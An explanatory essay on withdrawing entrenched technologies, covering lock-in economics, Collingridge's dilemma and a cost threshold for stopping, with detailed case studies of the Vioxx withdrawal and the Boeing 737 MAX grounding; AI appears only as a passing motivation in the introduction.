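# Withdrawing entrenched technologies despite high costs, and what this implies for AI

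## What withdrawing an entrenched technology involves

An entrenched technology is one that so many people, firms and other systems depend on that removing it is costly. Withdrawing it means ending its use, temporarily or permanently. Governments and companies have withdrawn the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the best-selling painkiller Vioxx, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, and Germany's nuclear reactors. Many countries took most of a century to act on asbestos after the first reports of lung disease. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, which companies, hospitals and armies are building into their work while experts still dispute its dangers.

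Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014), in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, pointed out that scholars of technology had long studied how new technologies spread but paid little attention to how old ones are withdrawn. They call the deliberate ending of a technology, together with the organisations, rules and habits around it, "discontinuation". They warn that the work of ending such a system may last longer than the work of governing it did.

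### How a technology becomes entrenched

Technologies stay entrenched partly because their owners have already paid for them. An owner keeps an obsolete machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert treats this as the least interesting kind of entrenchment, because it ends when the machine wears out.

People keep using a technology for longer when it depends on complementary equipment. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the English engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a wider spacing. None of the early equipment is still running, but track and wheels wear out at different times, and a railway that replaces one has to match the other.

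Skills can also entrench a technology. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced how a keyboard used on perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s became the standard by the mid-1890s. Touch typing made the difference, since instructors taught it on QWERTY from the outset. Changing a machine's keyboard became cheaper while retraining typists remained expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Older skills can also disappear once a trade stops teaching them, leaving it without a tested way to work without the newer system.

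A technology can also become entrenched because it is worth more to each user as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this with two technologies, A and B, which newcomers adopt one at a time. In Puffert's simple numerical version, half the newcomers lean towards A, which is worth 10 to them at the start, against 8 for B. The other half start with B at 10 and A at 8. Every ten earlier adopters add 1 to a technology's value. At first, the shares drift with the order in which people happen to arrive. But if A reaches 80 adopters while B has 50, a newcomer who leans towards B gets 8 + 8 = 16 from A and only 10 + 5 = 15 from B. That newcomer therefore chooses A, as does everyone afterwards.

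An entrenched technology can be worse than the one it beat. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer prefers A, so nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same 90 people had chosen it. Anyone who now switches to B alone gets only 4. A small subsidy will not close that gap of 15, and Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo this sort of lock-in. A user who switches alone takes a loss that users would avoid if they all switched together. This is a reason for somebody to hold stopping authority, the legal or practical power to order that a technology cease operating.

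The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that bad lock-ins last. They argued that people who can see a better outcome will find a way to reach it. For example, the seller of a better technology might price it below cost at first. If people still don't switch, switching probably costs more than it is worth. They also found that David had relied on dubious experiments to show the merits of the rival Dvorak keyboard, and that other studies put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert replies that adopters of a new technology seldom have the foresight this argument requires.

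The critics are right that a technology can be hard to leave even when nobody has a good reason to leave it. Their argument is weaker when the technology harms people who don't use it. For example, someone who buys spray cans gains almost nothing personally by protecting the ozone layer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Entrenchment matters more when people learn of a technology's harms late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young and easy to control, people generally know too little about its social harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

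Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have foreseen smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Decades later, when these harms were plain, the car was very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts the argument into logical form. Society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them, but prediction fails because it is unreliable, and by the time society reacts, the technology has become too rigid to control.

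Collingridge gave up on prediction and favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show quickly and cost little to undo. He also looked for features that make a technology hard to correct, whatever harms it causes. Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which Collingridge found in cases as different as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle.

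Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes also costs money. How much to spend on it depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know. A car maker in 1908 could not have predicted air pollution or worked out what monitoring it would cost. Croy says that prediction is a matter of degree, and gives the more modest advice that developers should make sure at least some of the options they pursue are easy to reverse.

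The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that industrial countries have brought many environmental and safety risks under control since the 1970s. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, such as smoke from combustion or waste from a factory. Civil aviation and nuclear power were less well understood, but their operators were competent and few enough to supervise, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Regulators still tended to act late. Countries started cleaning up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, and Parson counts this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. According to Parson, the hard cases involve a newly discovered mechanism of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to the technology,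 or capabilities too diffuse to define.

### When stopping is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that continued use does a serious harm that stopping would prevent, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. The cost has to include any harm done by the substitute, meaning whatever does the withdrawn technology's job afterwards. A country that closes its reactors and burns more coal must count the deaths from coal smoke. Leaving such things out invites a wrongful stop, a withdrawal that does more harm than leaving the technology in use would have done.

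More users usually mean more harm and a higher cost of stopping. If *H* and *C* grew at the same rate, the threshold *C*/*H* would not change. Entrenchment tends to raise the threshold because *C* tends to grow faster than *H*, as each user has more to lose once the old equipment is gone and other systems rely on the new equipment.

An invented example shows the effect. A technology starts with 100 users. If it is dangerous, it will do 10 units of harm to each, and stopping it would lose each user 1 unit. So *H* is 1,000, *C* is 100, and the authorities should stop it if they think *p*, the probability of danger, is above 10 percent. They put it at 5 percent and let the technology continue. Five years later there are 10,000 users, each of whom would lose 4 units, so *H* is 100,000 and *C* is 40,000. Evidence has raised *p* to 30 percent, but the threshold has risen to 40 percent. After ten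 years there are 100,000 users with 8 units each to lose, *p* is 70 percent and the threshold is 80 percent. When *p* reaches 90 percent, the authorities order a stop, at a loss of 800,000 units. The year-five estimate of 30 percent would have justified stopping the technology at launch, when the loss would have been 100 units.

They applied the rule correctly throughout, but it compares stopping now with never stopping, so it leaves out how today's decision changes later costs. Authorities who expected *C* to rise would have had reason to act below the 10 percent threshold, or at least to slow adoption or require users to keep a fallback. However, some evidence comes only from use, which is a reason against acting early. Collingridge would add that *p* may be little more than a guess in the early years.

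### Kinds of withdrawal

A temporary stop can allow time to gather evidence, with less loss than a permanent one. A grounding bars a type of aircraft from flying until its maker and operators meet stated conditions. It can take effect within hours and reach every aircraft of the type, and it leaves them in a safe state, meaning that they do no harm while halted. A moratorium suspends an activity for a set period or until someone settles an open question, though it often covers only new projects and lets existing ones continue.

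A ban forbids making, selling or using something, with no promise that it will be allowed again. Many bans apply only to new sales, so they do not affect the stock in use, meaning the units already installed or sold. A recall is a programme to repair, replace or take back products already sold, and it depends on finding their owners.

A phase-out spreads the withdrawal over years on a fixed timetable. The European Union phased out the incandescent light bulb by barring ordinary 100-watt bulbs from 2009, then lowering the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012. The steps gave substitutes time to mature, since LED lamps were not ready for the market until 2011. Stegmaier and colleagues call this an exceptional case because so few resisted. The manufacturers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed, and citizens petitioned against the ban only after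 the decision. One of the substitutes, the compact fluorescent lamp, contained mercury and soon faced a phase-out too.

All of these are deliberate acts, but technologies also fall out of use without one, as the steam car did when buyers preferred petrol engines. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* (Stegmaier and Kuhlmann, 2026) distinguishes this passive decline, in which a system weakens under uncoordinated pressures, from active discontinuation, in which somebody sets out to dismantle it. In a passive decline, most users leave when something else suits them better, whereas an active withdrawal makes them leave before they would have chosen to, and somebody has to bear the resulting loss.

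### The tasks of a withdrawal

Stegmaier and colleagues describe six strands of the work: agreeing on what the problem is, keeping it on the political agenda, building coalitions, finding policy instruments, reaching a binding decision, and "aftercare" for what remains. They stress that these are not successive steps. The practical tasks do have a rough order, though:

1. Show that the technology does harm, or is likely enough to.
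2. Order the stop, which takes someone with both the authority and the will.
3. Find substitutes, or decide to do without.
4. Clear the stock in use.
5. Settle who pays for the exit.
6. Decide whether the technology may return, and on what conditions.

Real withdrawals do not always follow this order. Regulators may ground an aircraft before anyone knows why it crashed, and a government may still be arguing over compensation years after a technology is withdrawn. Some of the work can continue indefinitely, because reactors leave waste behind and the worldwide ban on the pesticide DDT in farming still allows its use against disease-carrying insects.

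### Six cases

Six well-known cases vary enormously in how long these tasks took.

| Technology | Scale | First serious warning | Order to stop | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | About 390 aircraft in service | October 2018, first crash | March 2019 | March 2019; US passenger flights resumed in December 2020 |
| Vioxx | More than 80 million patients | March 2000, trial results | None; the maker, Merck, acted itself | September 2004 |
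| CFCs | About 1 million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s | 1974, ozone hypothesis | 1987, Montreal Protocol (cuts only; full phase-out agreed in 1990) | 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 in developing ones, with small exemptions |
| Takata airbags | About 67 million inflators in the United States alone | 2004, first known rupture in a car | November 2015, US federal order; recalls from 2008 | Incomplete |
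| German nuclear power | 17 reactors, over a fifth of electricity in 2010 | 1986, Chernobyl accident | 2002 law; new law in 2011 after a reprieve in 2010 | April 2023 |
| Asbestos | Nearly 5 million tonnes a year at the peak in the late 1970s | 1898, British factory inspectors' report | National bans only, such as Britain's in 1999 | None worldwide |

Choosing a "first serious warning" takes some judgement. Germany took 37 years to leave nuclear power counting from Chernobyl, but only 12 from the Fukushima accident of 2011.

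Famous cases are not a random sample either. Crashes, lawsuits and long political fights attract historians, and scholars choose cases for what they can learn from them. Collingridge relied on nuclear power, pollution and the car. The University of Twente's *Governance of Discontinuation of Sociotechnical Systems* project, which grew into the main research programme on the subject, began with nuclear power, combustion engines, DDT and light bulbs. We can learn from such cases how a withdrawal works and where it gets stuck, but not how often withdrawals succeed. Wrongful withdrawals are probably underrepresented too, because it is hard to prove that a technology would have been harmless once it is gone. Also missing are products that their makers quietly dropped early on after a bad test, and products whose harm nobody has noticed yet.

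## Showing that a best-selling product does harm: Vioxx

Harm should be easier to show for a medicine than for most products, because researchers can give the medicine to half of a group of patients, give the rest a placebo, and compare the results. Even so, the American drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before it stopped because of such a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, and Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004. Sales in 2003 were $2.5 billion.

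Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain and inflammation without damaging the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 promotes pain and inflammation, but COX-1 helps maintain the stomach lining, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocks mainly COX-2.

Both enzymes also affect clotting. COX-1 produces thromboxane, which makes blood platelets clump together, and COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and keeps platelets apart. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore reduces the substance that prevents clots without reducing the one that promotes them. Researchers had known since the mid-1990s that Vioxx lowered prostacyclin, but they did not know whether this would cause heart attacks.

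### A trial without a placebo

The first strong evidence of harm came from a trial that Merck ran to prove Vioxx's benefit to the stomach. In the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial, doctors in 22 countries randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx dose, 50 milligrams a day, was twice the maximum approved for long-term use. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that the two drugs worked equally well against arthritis. Over a median of nine months, patients on Vioxx had ulcers, bleeds and other important stomach events at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patients per year, against 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

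If patients on neither drug would have had heart attacks at a rate of 0.1 percent, the same as those on naproxen, then Vioxx quadrupled the risk. If their rate would have been 0.4 percent, the same as those on Vioxx, then Vioxx had no effect on the risk and naproxen prevented three-quarters of the heart attacks. A combination of the two effects would also fit the results. Telling these explanations apart required a group taking neither drug, which VIGOR did not have.

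Bombardier and colleagues, who included Merck employees, described the result as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen. This had some basis, because aspirin prevents heart attacks by stopping platelets from making thromboxane, and naproxen has a similar effect, though less completely and only for some hours. VIGOR had also excluded people who were taking aspirin. About 4 percent of its patients had a medical history that called for aspirin, and they suffered 38 percent of the heart attacks. Among the others, the heart attack rates were 0.2 percent on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen, a gap that chance could explain. But with so few heart attacks, a real doubling of the risk could easily have looked like chance.

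For Merck's reading to be right, naproxen had to prevent three-quarters of heart attacks, but no large trial had tested whether it protected the heart at all. The paper also did not discuss that the same biology that might make naproxen protective might make Vioxx dangerous.

### Four more years on sale

Merck submitted the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and other doctors soon questioned Merck's explanation of them. Mukherjee (2001) found that patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74 percent a year, against 0.52 percent in the placebo groups of earlier trials on preventing heart disease. The comparison was rough, since VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. The article called for more trials rather than a withdrawal.

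FDA staff prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to ask for further safety trials, but it sought only precautions on the label, which appeared in April 2002. Merck meanwhile pooled 23 of its own trials, with more than 28,000 patients, and found no significant excess of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths except when Vioxx was compared with naproxen.

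A long trial with a placebo group was already under way because Merck hoped that Vioxx would prevent polyps, growths in the large bowel that can turn cancerous. People who have had polyps removed do not usually need painkillers, so they can take a placebo for years. The Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx trial, or APPROVe, randomly assigned 2,586 of them to placebo or to 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day for three years. Committees that did not know which patients were taking Vioxx checked every serious clot, including heart attacks and strokes.

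*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had confirmed cardiovascular events in 3,059 patient-years, compared with 26 patients on placebo in 3,327 patient-years. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a ratio of 1.92. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, was 1.19 to 3.11. The trial stopped about two months early on the advice of its outside safety board and its steering committee, and Merck announced the withdrawal of Vioxx the same day.

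Naproxen could not explain this result, because the comparison group took a placebo. Naproxen might still have protected the heart a little, but Vioxx was clearly harmful itself.

Merck said the danger appeared only after 18 months of use. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on Vioxx and 20 on placebo had events. In the next 18 months, 24 on Vioxx and 6 on placebo did. But the rate on Vioxx rose only from 1.33 to 1.71 per 100 patient-years. The gap between the groups widened mostly because the placebo rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38, and there is no obvious reason why taking a placebo would lower risk after 18 months. Six events are also too few to support a firm conclusion. In 2006 the journal published a correction that removed the 18-month claim, after Merck found an error in its account of the statistical test.

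### When the risk could have been seen

Five weeks after the withdrawal, a team at the University of Berne led by Peter Jüni used a cumulative meta-analysis to argue in the *Lancet* that Merck should have acted several years earlier. A meta-analysis pools many trials, giving more weight to those with more information, and can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them. A cumulative meta-analysis adds the trials in date order and repeats the calculation after each one, which shows when the answer would have become clear to someone tracking the results.

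Jüni and colleagues found 18 trials of Vioxx in patients with arthritis or back pain. Before VIGOR, the pooled trials contained only 16 heart attacks among 5,193 patients, with no sign of danger. VIGOR raised the total to 40. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and those on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of those on a placebo or another painkiller. Later trials hardly changed this estimate of the risk.

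That early date depends heavily on VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen. In trials against naproxen the risk ratio was 2.93. Against placebo it was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, which is consistent with both no added risk and a doubling of the risk. Jüni and colleagues argued that the difference between these comparisons could well be due to chance. They also pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found that its users had only 14 percent fewer heart attacks, far too small a benefit to explain VIGOR. This is convincing, but ten of the 11 studies came out in 2002 or later. At the end of 2000 the pooled trials justified serious suspicion and an urgent comparison with placebo, but nobody could yet have ruled out Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart.

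In 2009, Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only trials against placebo. They had Merck's individual records for 20,152 patients in 30 trials. They counted deaths from any cause as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clots.

| Data up to | Jüni and colleagues: heart attacks, Vioxx against any comparison | Ross and colleagues: clots or death, Vioxx against placebo |
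|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | – | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| End of 2001 | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) | – |
| April 2002 | – | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | – | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

The figures are risk ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals. By Ross's count, the evidence against Vioxx reached the usual threshold of statistical significance in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Retesting the data after every trial makes a false positive more likely, so the June 2001 result, which only just met the threshold, is weaker than it looks, though the April 2002 result is firmer.

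Merck rejected the analysis. Its spokesman told MDedge, a medical news service, that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". HCPLive reported that Merck's chief executive had told the US Senate in November 2004 that the company's pooled trials showed no difference between Vioxx and placebo. All of Ross's team were or had been consultants to people suing Merck, which is a reason to check their work carefully. Their count included events that no committee had confirmed, but the trials were blinded, so doctors should have made mistaken reports about equally often in both groups. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one.

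Medical records might have given an earlier warning than trials. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used the records of British general practitioners to study 3,210 Vioxx users who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared the three months before the event with earlier three-month periods in the same person's life. Patients had been using Vioxx in 42 percent of the periods just before an event and 29 percent of the earlier ones. This method would have detected the danger within two years of the British launch. A more conventional comparison, between patients who had an event and similar patients who had not, would have taken three years.

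The estimated increase in risk was 83 percent with the first method and 18 percent with the second. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that comparing patients with their own past exaggerates the risk when prescriptions are rising, as one would expect after a launch. They also knew which drug and illnesses to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have been searching through many drugs and illnesses, and would have raised some false alarms.

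### Counting the harm

APPROVe's rates allow a rough estimate of how many people Vioxx harmed. The excess was 1.50 − 0.78 = 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, or one for every 139 people who took the drug for a year. American pharmacists filled about 107 million prescriptions for it. If each lasted a month, that comes to about 8.9 million patient-years, and so to

8.9 million × 0.72 / 100 ≈ 64,000

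extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots in the United States. The confidence interval for the excess runs from 0.19 to 1.25 per 100 patient-years, so the total could be anywhere between 17,000 and 111,000.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44 percent of such cases were fatal nationally, which would mean roughly 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. Their estimate of cases is higher than 64,000 even though it leaves out strokes. They applied risk ratios from the trials to the rates of heart disease among ordinary painkiller users, who were often in worse health than trial patients. More than 40 percent of Vioxx users in Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes had a history of cardiovascular disease, while only about 9 percent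 of APPROVe's patients had a history of symptomatic artery disease. Some ordinary users also took the higher dose.

A much larger estimate of 1.3 million extra events worldwide, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention as a possibility, is probably too high. It comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users, but APPROVe's patients took Vioxx for 2.4 years on average. Those 107 million prescriptions went to some 20 million Americans, which is about five months' supply each.

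Hospital statistics are even harder to interpret. *The Tell-Tale Heart* linked Vioxx and its rival celecoxib to an 18.5 percent rise in hospital stays for heart attacks while Vioxx was on sale. But cardiologists adopted a more sensitive definition of a heart attack in 2000, which would have raised the count anyway.

### Who held the evidence and who could act

Merck held most of the evidence. It had paid for all 18 trials in the Berne analysis, and it collected and kept the data from APPROVe, although the outside investigators had full access. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a history of these drugs, points out that the data behind the approval of Vioxx did not appear in a scientific journal until about a year and a half later. Jüni and colleagues needed FDA files for their analysis, and Ross and colleagues needed records that came out in lawsuits. Merck's data stayed out of public view for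 years, while some asbestos companies kept theirs hidden for decades.

The trial results Merck published were sometimes incomplete. The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group that Merck had reported to the FDA. Its authors replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for counting. Another trial, ADVANTAGE, compared Vioxx with naproxen in 5,586 people with osteoarthritis, and the published article omitted some of the deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts that the article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft and then sent it to him to edit.

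The FDA saw much of this material but had few ways to act on it. Once a drug was on the market, the agency could generally ask for a new safety trial but not order one, and it had to negotiate label wording with the manufacturer. It could begin formal proceedings to revoke an approval, but that required a strong case, and it could not order the trial that might have supplied one. The agency could at least have pressed publicly for a placebo-controlled trial, so its weak powers are only part of the explanation.

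In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers about Vioxx and two similar drugs, Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra. They agreed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, yet voted 17 to 15 that it could return to the market. The *New York Times* then reported that ten of the advisers had ties to the manufacturers. Without those ten, the vote would have gone 14 to 8 against Vioxx.

Comparing the benefits of Vioxx with its harms helps explain the split. Per 100 patient-years, patients on naproxen in VIGOR had 0.8 more perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds than patients on Vioxx, while patients on Vioxx in APPROVe had 0.72 more clots than patients on placebo. The trials involved different patients and doses, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an adviser could reasonably believe that somebody with a fragile stomach and a healthy heart was better off with Vioxx.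 The advisers also favoured keeping the two Pfizer drugs on the market, with strong warnings and no advertising to consumers. Merck never brought Vioxx back, and *Getting It Right* notes that the FDA nevertheless asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra soon after the advisers met.

Congress gave the FDA more power in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The agency can now require a company to run safety studies after approval, order changes to a label and restrict how doctors prescribe a drug, and it can fine companies that refuse. The act also required companies to post trial results in a public database, and required the FDA to build, by 2012, a system for searching the health records of 100 million patients. With these powers, the agency could have ordered a heart-safety trial of Vioxx as soon as it had read the VIGOR results. But the trial would have taken time, and the FDA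 would still have had to decide whether to leave Vioxx on sale until it finished.

### What the withdrawal cost

Vioxx was commercially entrenched but easy to replace. Patients could switch within days to naproxen, ibuprofen or Celebrex, and those with sensitive stomachs could also take an acid-suppressing medicine. Most patients would therefore have lost little by stopping, and a moderate probability of serious harm should have been enough to justify it. When Merck announced the withdrawal in 2004, it gave "the availability of alternative therapies" as a reason, but most of those alternatives had already been available in 2000.

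Some substitutes for Vioxx were no safer. *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of sales and several meta-analyses, put the common painkiller diclofenac in the same high-risk group as Vioxx. Patients who switched to diclofenac gave up a drug designed to protect the stomach and probably did little to lower their heart risk.

The substitutes did not work as well for other patients. Two economic studies used the sudden withdrawal as a natural experiment. Garthwaite (2012), in *The Economic Benefits of Pharmaceutical Innovations*, estimated that the withdrawal reduced overall participation in the American labour force by 0.35 percentage points and cost $19 billion in lost wages. Bütikofer and Skira (2018), in *Missing Work Is a Pain*, followed people with joint pain in Norwegian administrative records. Their sick days fell by 7 to 12 percent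 when Vioxx was introduced. When it was withdrawn, their sick days rose by 12 to 16 percent and their chance of receiving a disability pension in a given quarter rose by 6 to 15 percent.

The Norwegian evidence is more persuasive because the same pattern appeared in reverse when the drug was introduced. Both studies may overstate the effect of losing Vioxx alone, since bad news about Celebrex and Bextra followed within months and probably put patients off those drugs too. But they found a harm from the withdrawal that counting heart attacks would not reveal. This strengthens the case of the 17 advisers who would have let some patients have Vioxx back, though it does not show that the withdrawal was wrong.

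Merck lost a product that brought in about 11 percent of its revenue, and its shares fell by 27 percent on the day of the announcement. It fought the resulting lawsuits one by one and won most of those that reached a verdict. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims, which came from about 47,000 people. The settlement equaled slightly less than two years of Vioxx sales, and Merck had kept selling the drug for four years after learning the results of VIGOR. A firm in that position has little financial reason to search thoroughly for evidence that its product does harm, even if it believes its own explanation.

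### How typical Vioxx was

Drug withdrawals are not especially rare. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Canadian estimate that roughly 4 percent of new drugs leave the market because of serious side effects. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers cases from 1953 to 2013. The most common reason for withdrawal was liver damage, and in 72 percent of cases the evidence was anecdotal reports, such as doctors' accounts of individual patients. The median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal was six years. Vioxx was withdrawn somewhat faster, four and a half years after the first VIGOR results.

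Anecdotes can be good evidence when the injury is unusual. If several healthy young people suffer liver failure soon after starting the same pill, their doctors will suspect the pill. But heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis. About half of the events in APPROVe's Vioxx group would have happened without the drug, and no doctor could have told which ones. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also note that doctors and patients report fewer than one in ten serious drug reactions. A product that makes a common misfortune somewhat more common can therefore do far more damage than one that causes a rare disease, and stay on sale longer.

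Of the 462 withdrawn products that Onakpoya and colleagues counted, only 43 left the market worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* examined drugs that some governments had banned and others still listed as essential. Vioxx left every market at once because its only manufacturer decided to stop selling it.

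## Ordering a stop before the cause is known: the Boeing 737 MAX

The case against Vioxx took years of trials to build, but aviation regulators can act on much less evidence. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days of a crash that investigators had not yet explained. It was the model's second crash in less than five months. After the first, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, calculated that more would follow unless Boeing changed its software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

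### The software and the two crashes

The 737 was first approved in 1967. The MAX is an updated version with larger, more efficient engines, which made it less stable at a steep angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

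MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software pushed the nose down for up to 10 seconds. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds after they let go. It kept restarting until they turned off the stabiliser's motor with two cut-out switches. Few pilots knew any of this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual with the FAA's approval.

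On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counteract it, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the combined death toll to 346. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS on both flights.

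### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both organisations warned pilots that a bad sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and told them to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Neither document mentioned MCAS; the FAA had removed the name from its draft, and later said that the term might confuse pilots in an emergency because it wasn't in their manuals.

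The directive was a stopgap until Boeing redesigned the software. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the redesign would take about six weeks. The FAA expected the redesign by July 2019.

On 3 December, FAA staff completed a risk analysis using the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). They projected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if the software stayed unchanged, even with the directive in force. They assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years, and that 1 flight crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired.

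The Columbian reports that the FAA must order a correction when the projected number of crashes over a fleet's life exceeds 0.02. The projection for the MAX was 770 times that, so it clearly needed a fix. The FAA had to decide how long airlines could safely fly the plane without one. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, later said this was the purpose of the analysis.

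The FAA told the U.S. House of Representatives in written answers that TARAM only assists a review board of experts, and that the agency had acted immediately by issuing the directive and requiring a redesign. The board considered the MAX three times between 28 November and 6 February, with a Boeing safety engineer observing. Boeing has said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

### How much depended on one pilot in 100

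Fifteen crashes over 30 years can look like a distant problem, so it helps to convert the projection into a risk for the months when the aircraft flew without a fix. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years amounts to 144,000 aircraft-years, which gives

15.4 / 144,000 ≈ 0.000107

crashes per aircraft per year. Boeing had delivered roughly 330 aircraft by the end of 2018. In six months they would fly 165 aircraft-years, with 165 × 0.000107 ≈ 0.018 expected crashes, or about a 2 percent chance of one.

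The result changes in proportion to the share of crews who fail:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes in six months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.018 | 2 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 16 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 0.88 | 59 percent |

This is a simplification because it assumes that every aircraft has the same risk each year and that all 4,800 fly for the full 30 years. If they flew less than that in total, the annual risk per aircraft was higher. It also ignores fleet growth, although Boeing delivered nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes.

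If 1 misfire in 100 ends in a crash, 0.018 expected crashes implies about 1.8 misfires. The FAA's figures therefore implied that airline pilots would probably face this emergency once or twice more before July, and that only their response would prevent a crash.

There was already reason to doubt that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, later said Boeing's four-second assumption had not allowed for the many other alarms a failed sensor would set off.

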